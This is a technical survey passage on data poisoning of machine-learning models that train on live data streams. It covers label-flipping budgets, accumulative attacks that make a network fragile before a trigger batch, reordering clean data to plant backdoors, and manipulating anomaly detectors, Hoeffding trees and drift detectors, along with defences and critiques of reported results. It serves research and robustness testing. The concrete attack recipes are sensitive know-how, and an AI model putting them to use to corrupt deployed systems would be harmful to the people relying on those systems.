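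For independent examples, waiting may not cost much. In the linear model with a reversed target, an attacker who flips labels at random must flip half of them to bring the student halfway. One who flips only the labels furthest from zero can do it with about 12%, by choosing every example whose clean label is more than 1.54 standard deviations from zero. Past data are enough to set that cutoff. In a stream of 400 examples, about 49 would exceed it, give or take 7, so an attacker with a fixed budget would sometimes run out early or have a few points left over. Foresight would remove that small inefficiency. (These figures are new calculations and assume normal features and small steps.)

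For fixed datasets, *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) compares "nasty" attackers, who choose which examples to replace, with "malicious" ones, who can corrupt only randomly selected examples. Choosing gives the attacker only a constant-factor advantage against learners that discard contradictory examples. If such a learner withstands malicious corruption at some rate, a modified version withstands nasty corruption at a fixed fraction of that rate, somewhat under half. In the proof, a malicious attacker imitates a nasty one by using half of its corrupted examples for the new points and half for contradictory copies of the examples to be removed. The result doesn't cover online gradient descent, which learns from contradictory examples instead of discarding them.

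### Tests since 2024

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of greedy, planned and clairvoyant attacks since 2023. The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* still lists attacks on incrementally updated models as future work. Newer experiments mostly test one-step-ahead attacks without comparing them to planned ones.

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an attacker who can only flip labels. In each round, the attacker sees the current model and makes the flips that turn the gradient furthest from its clean direction. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that these flips are optimal for that round's objective when the learner averages the gradients. They did not optimise the effect on the final model, which they considered too hard. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack generally reduced accuracy more than the same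 number of random flips. The learners made 200 passes over their data, so the experiments did not test single-pass streams.

Calibration is not a problem in this attack, because the attacker has a fixed number of flips per round and no penalty for using them. Multiplying the value of the next model by 50 would not change which flips are best. A greedy attacker can still push the model in a short-sighted direction, but won't make changes that are far too small. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also found that, for the same number of flips, an attacker often did more damage with access to more examples. As in the teacher-student model, it helps to be able to choose the most influential examples.

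Bose and colleagues tested three simple attacks on linear classifiers that separate pairs of classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with 1% to 5% of the stream poisoned. Two used the gradient of the attacker's objective to design a poison point for the current model, and the third flipped the label of an arbitrary example. The damage always stayed below the upper limit that Bose and colleagues had calculated for any attacker who reacts to the model. The limit may be loose or the attacks may be weak, and testing an attack that plans ahead would help to tell which.

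Other recent papers also limit what the attacker knows about the present. The attacker in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) knows the weights and the update rule but not the clean examples in the current batch. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024), which concerns models that keep adapting to their users' queries, argues that a realistic attacker sees neither the live weights nor other users' queries. Both of the older studies let even their weaker attackers see the current model and the current example. Their results therefore show that an attack can work without knowledge of future data, but not that an attacker without access to the current model and example could do as well.

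A tester can measure how much foresight helps an attacker against a particular learner by running the same search twice, with the same budget and the same rules about positions. The first run uses the real stream, including future examples. The second uses only the examples that have already arrived, fills in the rest of the stream by sampling from them, and plans again after each update. If the damage is similar, the clairvoyant test was a fair guide to a well-informed attacker who cannot see ahead. If the second attack does much less damage, the tester should check how far ahead it planned before attributing the difference to the learner, since Zhang and colleagues' planner also fell short when it planned only 20 steps ahead.

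## Testing neural networks that train on live data

Many of the calculations so far depend on properties of linear models that neural networks lack. In a regularised linear model trained in small steps, early poison fades because each update shrinks its effect. A neural network's loss is not convex, so its curvature h can be negative in some directions. Where λ + h is below zero, the shrink factor 1 − η(λ + h) is above 1, and each update enlarges the effect of earlier poison.

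Networks also usually learn from batches, so one poison point in a batch of 100 supplies only 1% of the average gradient, unless its own gradient is unusually large. The point's effect depends on the optimiser too, which is the rule that turns gradients into updates. With momentum, each update adds a fraction of the previous update, typically 0.9, to the new gradient step. At 0.9, a gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far as it does in its first update. If an operator undoes a bad update but keeps the stored momentum, later updates will still do most of the damage.

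### How a network becomes fragile while its accuracy holds

Pang and colleagues designed a two-stage attack. In the first stage, called the accumulative phase, the attacker slightly alters many batches while keeping accuracy within a normal range. The attacker then sends one more batch, the trigger, which ruins the model.

Suppose the model takes a step of size β on the trigger batch. Let g_val be the gradient of the loss on clean validation data and g_trigger the gradient on the trigger batch. To first order,

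loss after the step ≈ loss before the step − β (g_val · g_trigger)

In ordinary training the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, so their dot product is positive and the loss falls. If the dot product is large and negative, the step raises the loss sharply. An attacker who poisons only the trigger batch can change only g_trigger. But both gradients also depend on the current weights, which earlier batches helped to set. An attacker who controls those batches can steer the model towards weights where the loss is still low but the dot product is very negative.

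Models with identical predictions can change by different amounts when trained on the same example. Consider a network with two weights, u and v, whose score for an input x is u × v × x. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give the input x = 1 a score of 1. If each model takes one gradient step of size 0.1 on that input with the wrong label, −1, using the logistic loss, the first model's score falls to 0.86 and the second's to −6.3, because the gradient for v is proportional to u.

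A linear model cannot become fragile in this way. Without a regulariser, learning from an example x changes the score of another input x′ by ηyp(x·x′). Earlier poisoned examples can affect only p, which never exceeds 1.

To build up the fragility, the attacker alters each batch so that its gradient aligns with a weighted sum of two other gradients. One is the gradient of the unaltered batch, which keeps the model accurate. The other is the gradient of the product g_val · g_trigger with respect to the weights, which makes the product more negative as the model trains. The attacker needs the current weights and the trigger batch to do this. An attacker who supplies the trigger already has that batch, but one who uses a clean batch as the trigger must know a future batch in advance.

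### What the accumulative attack achieved

In the main demonstration, a ResNet-18 image classifier first trained on clean CIFAR-10 data for 40 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 100. After an accumulative phase of 1,000 poisoned updates, its accuracy was 82.09%. A single update on a clean trigger batch then cut it to 27.66%. Without the accumulative phase, one poisoned batch lowered accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

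These figures overstate what an attacker who supplies only data can do. They come from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices compute gradients on their own data and send them to a shared model. The simulated attacker edited the gradients directly. Altering images cannot produce every gradient an attacker might want, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights.

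Pang and colleagues also tested attacks that altered only images. With pixel changes of up to a tenth of the full range, the accumulative phase and an optimised trigger lowered accuracy from 81.16% to 70.13% in one update. A poisoned trigger alone lowered it by 2.86 points. In another set of runs, poisoning only 10% of each batch still lowered accuracy by 6.23 points, compared with 12.03 points when the whole batch was poisoned.

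Some of the reported accuracy drops depended on raising the learner's momentum from 0.9 to 1.1 during the accumulative phase. At 1.1, the weight of old gradients grows by 10% per update instead of shrinking. An attacker who only supplies data cannot change that setting, so a tester should not count those results as data poisoning.

The 4.76% share of poison mentioned earlier comes from the main demonstration, which had two poisoned epochs after 40 clean ones. In a stream, this share depends on how much clean data came before the attack, whereas an attacker who poisons 10% of a fixed dataset makes every epoch 10% poison, however long training lasts. After 100 clean epochs, the same two poisoned epochs would make up 1.96% of the total, although the attacker would have altered just as many examples. When Pang and colleagues tried this longer clean phase, accuracy still fell to about 25% at one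 setting.

The 4.76% figure assumes that the attacker alters everything in the two epochs. In the federated simulation, altering one gradient in each batch of 100 could be enough, because the attacker could choose it to cancel the other 99 and produce any total. That would reduce the share to 0.048%. Testers should therefore also report what share of each batch and how many consecutive batches were poisoned.

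### What a steady accuracy curve can hide

A model's accuracy can stay steady while its stream is being poisoned, because accuracy measures current predictions and the accumulative attack changes how the model will respond to its next update. A tester can measure this response by copying the model, training the copy on one more batch and scoring it, then repeating the test with other clean and mildly poisoned batches. These tests could still miss fragility to a trigger unlike any batch the tester tried. Restoring a saved model after a collapse may not help, since a copy saved during the accumulative phase is already fragile.

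No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the accumulative attack, but two newer studies of networks that learn a sequence of tasks also found that accuracy can be misleading. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, the attacker poisoned 10 of 100 tasks built from CIFAR-100. The network's accuracy did not clearly reveal the attacks, but a check on its weight updates flagged all of them. The check compares two consecutive updates, because a large update may come either from poison or from a clean task repairing earlier damage. It raises an alarm when its score is well above the recent average. An attacker who alters every batch for a long time might raise that average too, so a check that catches occasional attacks may miss an accumulative one.

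*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* describes another way that testing can miss an attack. Operators often hold back part of each new task to measure accuracy. If the attacker has poisoned the whole task, the held-back examples contain the same corruption, and the model appears to do well on them. In one CIFAR-10 test, the attacker applied an ordinary image corruption to one of the two classes in a single task. This reduced the network's final accuracy over all five tasks from 60.5% to 46.0%.

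That study's detector, which looks for unusual changes in the network's internal activations, caught 60% of such attacks and 80% of simpler ones that corrupted every class. Its overall accuracy was 86.2% in the first test and 92.3% in the second, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 92%, because 92% of the test tasks were clean. These figures imply that about two-thirds of the alarms were false in the first test and about half in the second.

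### Detecting accumulative poison

*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence against the accumulative attack. It runs each incoming image through both the current model and an older saved copy and measures how much their outputs differ. The attacker designs poison for the current model, so the older one tends to produce a different output. When the difference exceeds a threshold, the defence adjusts the image in small steps that lower the model's loss, stopping once the difference falls below the threshold or it reaches its step limit.

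The table shows results for a ResNet-18 that started at 86.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Gradient clipping limits the size of each update, and the adversarial-training defence corrects every image without first checking whether it is poisoned.

| Defence | Accuracy after the trigger | Accuracy after 100 clean batches | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 84.4% | 0.021 |
| Gradient clipping | 75.1% | 86.2% | 0.025 |
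| Adversarial training | 75.3% | 77.2% | 0.374 |
| Comparison with an older model | 77.3% | 84.7% | 0.324 |

The new defence did best under attack, but it was only 2.2 points better than clipping, which took less than a tenth of the time and was more accurate on clean data. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the defence beat clipping by 0.5 points under attack. It also did not stop all the damage before the trigger, by which time accuracy had already fallen to 81.2%.

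The signal is also less reliable for some networks and some older copies. For ResNet, the average difference between the two models' outputs was 0.73 on clean images and 4.02 on poisoned ones when the older copy was 28 epochs old. For VGG-11, with a copy four epochs old, the difference was wrongly larger on clean images (0.52) than on poisoned ones (0.33). Choosing the threshold also involves a compromise. In one test, a high threshold let 87.5% of the poison through, while a low one let through 12.5% but reduced accuracy from 87.1% to 80.8%.

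Zhu and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the check and tries to keep the two models' outputs similar. Under the strictest similarity constraint, the trigger lowered an undefended model's accuracy by 5.4 points instead of 30.0. Evading the check therefore weakened the attack, but this result does not show how well the defended model would withstand such an attacker.

### Changing only the order of clean data

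An attacker who cannot alter any example may still be able to change the order in which examples arrive. In the attack by Shumailov and colleagues, the attacker trains a small substitute network alongside the victim and ranks examples by their loss on it. Sorting individual images by loss groups easy ones together and hard ones together, so the batches no longer represent the whole dataset. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 32, this cut the victim's best accuracy from 90.5% to between 26% and 31%. The victim reached that accuracy in the first epoch, when the attacker was still only collecting data, and afterwards did little better than random guessing.

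The smaller loss from rearranging whole batches, described earlier, probably came more from repetition than from order, because the attacker kept reusing the data from the first epoch. When the researchers drew new data every epoch before rearranging the batches, the loss was at most 1.64 points. A single-pass stream has no repeated batches, so this figure is the better estimate of the loss that batch order alone can cause there.

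The attacker can do more by choosing which clean images enter a batch, with repeats allowed. Shumailov and colleagues selected clean images whose combined gradient resembled that of poisoned ones. When the attacker had access to the model, this planted a backdoor that worked on 91% of images containing the trigger pattern, compared with more than 99% when the training images were actually poisoned.

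Steering a network to exact target weights seems much harder. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes a test that tried one update on each training example and measured whether the weights moved closer to the target. It concludes that reordering the examples is unlikely to produce the target weights.

The newest test of ordering targets a weakness of networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero and pass no gradient back when their input is negative. A unit whose input is negative for every example can stop learning permanently. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, tried to cause this by choosing which MNIST images a network saw first. At each position, their attacker picked the image that most reduced the sum of one layer's weights. Putting 100 chosen images before the other 59,900 lowered accuracy from 92.96% to 92.06%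 after one epoch, and from 95.93% to 95.04% after five. The one-epoch result is closer to what would happen in a single-pass stream. Both results come from one run per condition, so chance could explain some of the difference.

A random shuffle that the attacker cannot control would prevent most of these attacks. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes fixing the order with a publicly known random-number generator, so that others can check that nobody chose it. A live learner can shuffle only the examples it has already collected, so it would have to wait until it had enough of them that an attacker couldn't search for a seed that gives a harmful order.

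### Turning harmful gradients into images

Attackers who can send gradients directly have long been able to ruin neural networks, while data poisoning has usually done much less damage. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* describes a poisoning attack that narrows this gap. At every update, the attacker calculates a harmful gradient and adjusts the pixels of some images until their gradient resembles it. Techniques for reconstructing private images from gradients work in much the same way, except that here there may be no real image that produces the desired gradient.

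In one experiment, an attacker tried three kinds of harmful gradient on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The first was meant to reverse the learner's average gradient, and the second to turn it at right angles. With 1% poison, both only slowed training slightly. The third, called Little is Enough, shifts each coordinate of the average clean gradient by a multiple of its usual variation. With the same 1% poison, it made three of four runs diverge under ordinary gradient descent. The attacker made new poison at every step using the current weights, and was therefore much stronger than one who adds 1% poison to a dataset once.

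The attack did not stop the network from learning under Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's typical recent size. The table shows the network's best validation accuracy and when it was reached.

| Poison in each batch | Best accuracy under Adam | Epoch reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 4 |
| 1% | 66.3% | 6 |
| 10% | 65.7% | 10 |
| 20% | 62.1% | 22 |

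Adam's rescaling explains part of this. Suppose a weight's gradient has long been 1 and one poisoned batch makes it 100. Plain gradient descent takes a step 100 times its usual size, but Adam, with its common decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, takes a step only 3.3 times its usual size. The spike stays in Adam's running average of squared gradients, so 1,000 updates later the steps for normal gradients are still less than half their usual size. Adam can therefore prevent a sudden collapse, but it can also slow the model's recovery when it trains on clean examples again.

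Rescaling is not a sufficient defence, however. When the attacker sent harmful gradients directly, 1% was enough to reduce the Adam-trained network to random guessing. The images failed against Adam because they did not reproduce those gradients closely enough, so a better method of finding images might succeed.

Li and colleagues tested a less demanding version of gradient inversion. Their attacker built a damaged network offline, made 200 images to match its gradients and added them once to the 60,000 MNIST training images. Separately initialised networks then trained on the shuffled data. After five epochs, most had 86–88% accuracy instead of about 96%. The optimiser was Adadelta, which also rescales gradients, so rescaling does not always prevent lasting damage.

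Each attack gave all 200 images the same label, and accuracy fell by 8 to 10 points, which is about the percentage of test images that show any one digit. The networks may therefore have stopped recognising a single digit rather than become worse at all of them. Measuring accuracy separately for each digit would show whether this happened. Adding 2,000 images spread over all ten labels did less lasting harm, and accuracy returned to about the clean level within five epochs.

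### Networks that learn from their users' queries

Some networks keep adapting to the unlabelled images that users submit, a practice called test-time adaptation. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* argues that earlier tests exaggerated the danger of poisoning, partly because they let attackers tailor poison to other users' images in the same batch. Many networks rescale their internal values using averages over the batch, so the poison could cause errors on those images immediately, even if the network learned nothing harmful from it.

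In tests without this advantage, the adaptation methods were more robust than previously believed. The attacker trained a substitute on the live model's answers to the attacker's own queries, without using the live weights. Poison made with this substitute worked about as well as that made with full access. Keeping the weights secret may therefore give little protection if users can see the model's output probabilities.

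*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes a stealthier attack, which makes the adapting network misclassify only inputs that carry a chosen trigger, while predictions on other inputs still look normal. The attack needs no access to the original training data, so a network that was clean when installed can acquire a backdoor while in use.

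## Testing streaming classifiers that do not use gradient descent

Many streaming classifiers update averages or counts instead of following a gradient. The simplest ones keep a running mean. A nearest-centre classifier keeps one mean per class and assigns each new example to the class whose mean is closest. An anomaly detector may keep a single mean, the centre of normal data, and raise an alarm when an example lies more than a fixed radius r from it.

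### Dragging a running mean

If a centre c is the mean of n points and a new point x arrives, the centre becomes c + (x − c)/(n + 1), so averaging over all past data acts like gradient descent with a 1/t step size. As in an unfiltered linear model, an attacker can cause all the damage with one extreme point. For example, when n = 100, a point at distance 101r from the centre moves it by r.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector that learns only from points it accepts, which are those within distance r of its centre. The attacker knows the current centre and can add points but not alter existing ones. The goal is to move the centre until the detector accepts a particular malicious example. The best poison point lies at distance r from the current centre, in the direction of that example. Each accepted point moves the centre and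 the region around it, so the attacker can place the next point further in that direction.

The i-th poison point moves the centre by about r/(n + i), so i points move it by about r·ln((n + i)/n) in total. The number of points needed therefore grows exponentially with the distance. With n = 100, moving the centre by r takes about 172 points, and moving it by 2r takes about 639.

This protection depends on the detector never discarding old points or reducing their weight relative to new ones. If it always gives a new point a weight of 1/n, which amounts to a constant step size, each poison point moves the centre by r/n. A sliding window that drops its oldest point gives even less protection. Kloft and Laskov treat it as essentially equivalent to the constant step, but at first each poison point both pulls the centre towards itself and replaces a clean point that held the centre back. The last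 row of the table is a new calculation of this effect.

| Memory, with n = 100 | Points to move the centre by r | Points to move it by 2r |
|---|---|---|
| All past data | 172 | 639 |
| Constant weight of 1/100 | 100 | 200 |
| Last 100 points | 70 | 117 |

Kloft and Laskov also tried a window that drops the stored point nearest to the new one, which should preserve the variety of the data. In simulations, the centre still moved linearly. The attack was faster in higher dimensions, where it eventually overtook the attack on the constant-weight detector.

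### How much of the traffic the attacker needs

These figures assume that no clean points arrive during the attack. When clean points do arrive, they pull the centre back, and the pull grows with the distance it has moved. If a fraction ν of the traffic is poison, the average shift levels off at ν/(1 − ν) radii. An attacker with 10% of the traffic can therefore move the centre by only 0.11 radii on average, however long the attack lasts.

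Kloft and Laskov proved this limit for the constant-weight detector. The same balance applies to a detector with unlimited memory, so the eventual shift is no smaller, but it takes longer to reach. With 10% poison and n = 100, the constant-weight detector gets 90% of the way to the limit after about 255 arrivals, and the unlimited-memory detector after about 1,190.

The proof assumes that the detector learns from every clean point, including those it would now reject. A detector that discards rejected points could discard more of its clean data as the centre moves, leaving less to pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analysed a detector that returns to a safe state and stops learning when its false-alarm rate exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5%, the limit for an attacker with 10% of the traffic rises only from 0.111r to 0.117r.

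They tested the theory on 2,950 ordinary web requests and 20 kinds of exploit. The exploits lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the detector's boundary, so an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to get them accepted. For one exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

At such short distances, keeping every past point hardly slows an attacker who controls all the traffic. With 1,000 stored points, a shift of 0.179r takes about 196 poison points instead of 179. The exponential growth matters only when the malicious example is far from normal data.

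### How a Hoeffding tree grows

A decision tree classifies an example by applying a series of tests to its features. *Mining High-Speed Data Streams* (Domingos and Hulten, 2000) introduced the Hoeffding tree, a decision tree built from a stream in constant time per example. The tree starts as a single leaf. Each arriving example passes down the tree to a leaf, which counts how often each feature value has occurred with each label.

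From these counts, the leaf calculates how much each possible question would reduce its uncertainty about the label. This reduction is called the information gain. With two classes, it lies between 0 and 1. The leaf splits on the best feature once its gain exceeds that of the second best by more than

√(R² ln(1/δ) / (2n))

n is the number of examples at the leaf, R is the range of the gain, and δ is the accepted probability of choosing the wrong feature by chance. With n = 200, R = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, the required lead is about 0.20. The small δ does not protect against poisoning, because the bound assumes the examples are drawn at random.

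Suppose a leaf in a spam filter has received 200 messages, half of them spam. The word "prize" agrees with the label in 170 of them, meaning it appears in a spam message or is missing from a legitimate one. "Offer" agrees in 140. Their gains are 0.39 and 0.12, so "prize" leads by 0.27 and the leaf splits on it.

An attacker can delay the split by flipping the labels of four messages, two in each class, where "prize" agrees with the label and "offer" does not. Each flip makes "prize" less predictive of the label and "offer" more predictive, so the lead of "prize" falls to 0.198, just below the threshold. With 28 such flips, "offer" leads by 0.23, and the leaf splits on the wrong word.

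Random flips are much less effective. It takes about 13 of them to delay the split. As long as they affect fewer than half the labels, they make both words less predictive without putting "offer" ahead on average. A test that uses only random flips may therefore miss that an attacker can choose the split.

Delays don't last forever, because implementations force a split when two features stay close. By default, Weka, a machine-learning toolkit, checks a leaf every 200 examples and breaks the tie once the required lead falls below 0.05. With δ = 10⁻⁷, that first happens at the check after 3,400 examples. An attacker who flips slightly more than 7.5% of the labels can keep "offer" barely ahead until then. This takes about 256 flips instead of 28, but a smaller share of the examples than the 14% needed for a wrong split at the first check. (These figures are new calculations and ignore chance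 variation.)

### Why a wrong split lasts

*Emergent and Unspecified Behaviors in Streaming Decision Trees* (2020) explains that after a leaf splits, the old node only passes examples down to the new leaves. A standard Hoeffding tree never reconsiders the split, so later clean data cannot remove it. The new leaves can still learn. In the spam example, both could later split on "prize" and recover most of the lost accuracy. But each leaf receives only part of the stream and needs enough examples of its own before it can split, so the tree learns more slowly and ends up larger.

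*Extremely Fast Decision Tree* (2018) describes a variant that can replace a split when it finds a better one. It also splits earlier, because it compares the best feature with not splitting at all. In the spam example, both words would still have gains above 0.20 after 16 flips, with "offer" slightly ahead, so the variant would make the wrong split then instead of after 28 flips. Later clean examples could reverse that split, so a tester should measure both the initial damage and the recovery.

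The variant uses more memory because it has to store counts at every node. *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift* (2026) still compares both kinds of tree in ensembles, which combine the predictions of many trees.

### When the learner replaces its own models

Streaming systems often use a drift detector to detect when old data no longer represent new data. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes a common design with two alarms. After the first alarm, the system starts storing recent examples and training a new model on them. After the second, it replaces the old model with the new one. An ensemble can replace individual members in the same way.

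Many drift detectors monitor the model's error rate, which wrong labels raise even when the model's predictions are correct. An attacker can therefore trigger the replacement of a tree and also supply some of the new tree's training data. For example, if a tree trained on 100,000 clean examples is replaced by one trained on the latest 1,000, of which 300 are poison, the poison is about 0.3% of the whole stream but 30% of the new tree's training data. Turning off replacement would prevent this but would also stop the system from adapting to real change, and it is difficult to tell poison from natural drift.

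The attacker may also want to avoid triggering the drift detector. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that it is possible to construct streams with changes that common detectors miss. The paper does not measure the damage to a classifier.

Korycki and Krawczyk tested a Hoeffding tree that adapts to drift, paired with each of five standard detectors, on 12 streams of between one and 9.6 million examples. In one experiment, they gave 5% to 25% of the examples a random wrong label. Performance remained acceptable at 5% and 10%, but at higher rates it often approached random guessing.

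In a second experiment, they injected between 10 and 100 blocks of 250 artificial examples, each forming a consistent false pattern. With enough blocks, the tree performed worse than random guessing whichever standard detector it used. The 100 blocks contain 25,000 examples, at most 2.5% of the original stream. This result suggests that concentrated, consistent poison is far more damaging than scattered errors.

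The size of the effect is surprising, though. If the blocks were evenly spaced, even the shortest streams would have about 10,000 clean examples between them, which should give a replacement tree time to recover. The paper's summary measure doesn't help explain the effect. Korycki and Krawczyk define it as the share of performance lost, so lower should be better, but their tables treat higher values as better. On one stream, their detector scores 0.85 and the weakest competitor 0.55, which by their definition would mean that their detector lost 85% of its performance. The accuracy curves are therefore safer evidence than these scores.

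Neither attack adapted to the learner. The flips were random, and data generators produced the false patterns without using the tree's current splits or the detector's state. An attacker who used that information might need fewer examples.

Results for forests trained on fixed data are a poor guide here, because those forests have no drift detector to exploit. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping up to 20% of the labels in two image datasets lowered a random forest's accuracy by at most 0.75 percentage points.

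### The 2026 test on connected devices

*Online AutoML*, from October 2026, tested five streaming learners on network traffic from connected devices. Two were single trees (a standard Hoeffding tree and an adaptive version) and three were ensembles (Leveraging Bagging, Adaptive Random Forest and Streaming Random Patches). The attacks flipped randomly chosen training labels or added random noise of up to 10% of each feature's range. The study also tried adversarial training, a defence that trains on each example and a copy altered by the same kind of attack.

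The table gives the accuracy after label flipping.

| Learner | Defence | No poison | 40% flipped | 100% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | No | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Hoeffding tree | Yes | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | No | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | Yes | 94.2% | 5.8% | 70.3% |
| Leveraging Bagging | No | 89.8% | 19.1% | 5.8% |
| Leveraging Bagging | Yes | 42.9% | 29.6% | 54.3% |
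| Adaptive Random Forest | No | 94.2% | 83.9% | 5.8% |
| Adaptive Random Forest | Yes | 12.3% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| Streaming Random Patches | No | 93.6% | 28.6% | 5.5% |
| Streaming Random Patches | Yes | 11.2% | 15.3% | 90.6% |

The single trees had probably learned almost nothing, which would explain why 40% poison did not seem to hurt them. Their accuracy was 94.2%, and their precision, averaged over the classes in proportion to their size, was 88.8%. A model that always predicts a class making up 94.2% of the data gets the same scores, apart from rounding, because its average precision is the square of its accuracy. Flipping 40% of the labels at random still leaves that class with about 59% of them, so the model keeps predicting it. Flipping every label makes the other class the majority, and accuracy drops to 5.8%. A tester should report how many examples of the rare class a model detects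 before calling it robust.

Leveraging Bagging had learned to recognise some of the rare class, so its collapse at a 40% poisoning rate is more informative. But accuracy does not always fall as the poisoning rate rises. With feature noise, Leveraging Bagging's accuracy was 89.4% without poison, 60.7% at a 40% rate and 94.2% at 100%. The study leaves repeated runs and significance tests to future work, so chance may explain some of these swings.

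The results for adversarial training are also weak evidence of protection. Its main success, 90.6% accuracy for Streaming Random Patches, came when the attacker had flipped every label. The defence flips labels again, which can restore the true ones. With clean data, the same step adds false labels, and accuracy fell from 93.6% to 11.2%. Both results would make sense if the learner receives each altered copy after the original and gives more weight to recent data. To benefit from this defence, an operator would already have to know that nearly all the labels are wrong.

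Adversarial training sometimes helped against feature noise, but it was not reliable there either. At the 40% rate, it raised Leveraging Bagging's accuracy from 60.7% to 90.4%, but at the 100% rate, it lowered the standard Hoeffding tree's accuracy from 94.2% to 72.1%.

The study also checked whether drift alarms coincided with poisoned examples. The Hoeffding tree produced 13 alarms without poison, 13 with 40% of the labels flipped and 10 with all of them flipped. None of the alarms in the label-flipping tests matched a flipped example, which makes little sense at the 100% rate, where every training example had a flipped label. The alarms may have come from the test data, in which case the comparison cannot show whether poison triggered them.

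### Tests with an attacker who adapts

*Analysis of Causative Attacks Against SVMs Learning from Data Streams* (Burkard and Lagesse, 2017) studies a targeted attack on a support vector machine that learns from a stream. Like Kloft and Laskov's attack, it does more than add random noise. The paper examines how the attack affects common performance measures and proposes a new measure for detecting it. Zhang and colleagues classify the attack as heuristic and clairvoyant.

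The closest model for an attack on streaming trees is an attack on trees trained on fixed datasets. Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024), in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, assume an attacker who knows the training data and algorithm and can flip a limited number of labels. Their greedy attack estimates the damage from flipping each label, makes the most harmful flip and repeats. To save time, it retrains only the part of the tree that a flip would change.

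The attack works because a split's gain depends only on the number of examples of each class on each side. With two classes, the attacker therefore has only four kinds of flip to consider for each split. In one small example, one flip reduces the gain from 0.16 to 0.05 and another raises it to 0.44. Nodes deep in the tree contain fewer examples, so one flip is more likely to change their splits. Calzavara and colleagues found that their attacks did more damage than existing methods, ran faster, or both, and that two defences reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

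Nobody appears to have adapted this attack to a Hoeffding tree, but much of it should carry over. The leaves store the necessary counts, so a white-box attacker can calculate which flips would delay a split or change the chosen feature. Depth matters less for flips, because under Weka's defaults even a deep leaf must collect 200 examples before the tree first checks whether to split it.

An attacker who can insert examples can also target a leaf that clean data rarely reach. Suppose a leaf receives about 10 of every 10,000 clean examples. If the attacker inserts 190 examples designed to reach it over that period, they supply 95% of the evidence for its first possible split but less than 2% of the stream. Overall accuracy would barely change, so a tester should also measure accuracy at each leaf.

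## Filtering incoming examples

Discarding suspicious examples before the learner updates on them can protect it from poisoning. Wang and colleagues analysed four such filters for a linear classifier trained by online gradient descent with a constant step size and no regulariser. They assumed that the attacker knows the filter and sends only examples that pass it. Under this assumption, the filter never removes any poison, so it can protect the learner only by limiting what the attacker can send.

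### What each filter lets through

In the table, μ₊ and μ₋ are the class centres, which are the averages of the positive and negative examples in a clean set that the learner collected beforehand. μ_y is the centre for the incoming example's label.

| Filter | An example passes if |
|---|---|
| Norm bound | its length ‖x‖ is at most R |
| Trusted labeller | its length is at most R, and a trusted person or program supplies the label |
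| Distance to class centre | its length is at most R, and ‖x − μ_y‖ is at most τ |
| Slab | its length is at most R, and (μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y) lies between −τ and τ |

The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two class centres. An example can be very unusual in every other direction and still pass if its length is at most R. Lowering τ makes either of the last two filters stricter.

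### Why a norm bound never stops the attack

Suppose the current weights are wₜ and the target model is w\*. In the Simplistic attack, every poison point has the label +1 and features γ(w\* − wₜ), so it points straight at the target. After the update,

wₜ₊₁ − w\* = (1 − ηγ / (1 + exp(γ wₜ·(w\* − wₜ)))) (wₜ − w\*)

The exponent never exceeds γ‖w\*‖², so each poison point removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. If the starting distance is D and each point leaves at most a fraction r of what remains, the attacker gets within ε of the target after about ln(D/ε)/ln(1/r) points. Getting ten times closer takes the same number of extra points each time. The norms of the poison points shrink with the distance, so later points pass any norm bound that the first one passes.

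A smaller R slows the attack. When R is small, the attacker needs roughly 2D ln(D/ε)/(ηR) points, so halving R doubles that number. But R cannot shrink very far, because the same bound applies to clean examples.

Take a learner with a step size of 0.01 and weights of length 1, and let the target be the exact reverse of those weights. With R = 1, the Simplistic attack needs about 1,850 points to cover 99% of the distance, and about 920 more for each further factor of ten. An attacker who only wants errors needs far fewer. If every poison point has the full length of 1, about 163 bring the weights to zero, and one or two more reverse every prediction. With R = 0.5, it takes about 357. (These counts are new calculations and assume that the poison comes after the last clean example.)

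### When no number of poison points is enough

Some filters make a target permanently unreachable because they restrict the total change an attacker can make to the weights. An example with the label −1 produces the same update as its mirror image with the label +1, so every example can be treated as having the label +1. Each update then adds a positive multiple of a permitted example to the weights. The total change over the stream, divided by the sum of the multipliers, is therefore a weighted average of permitted examples.

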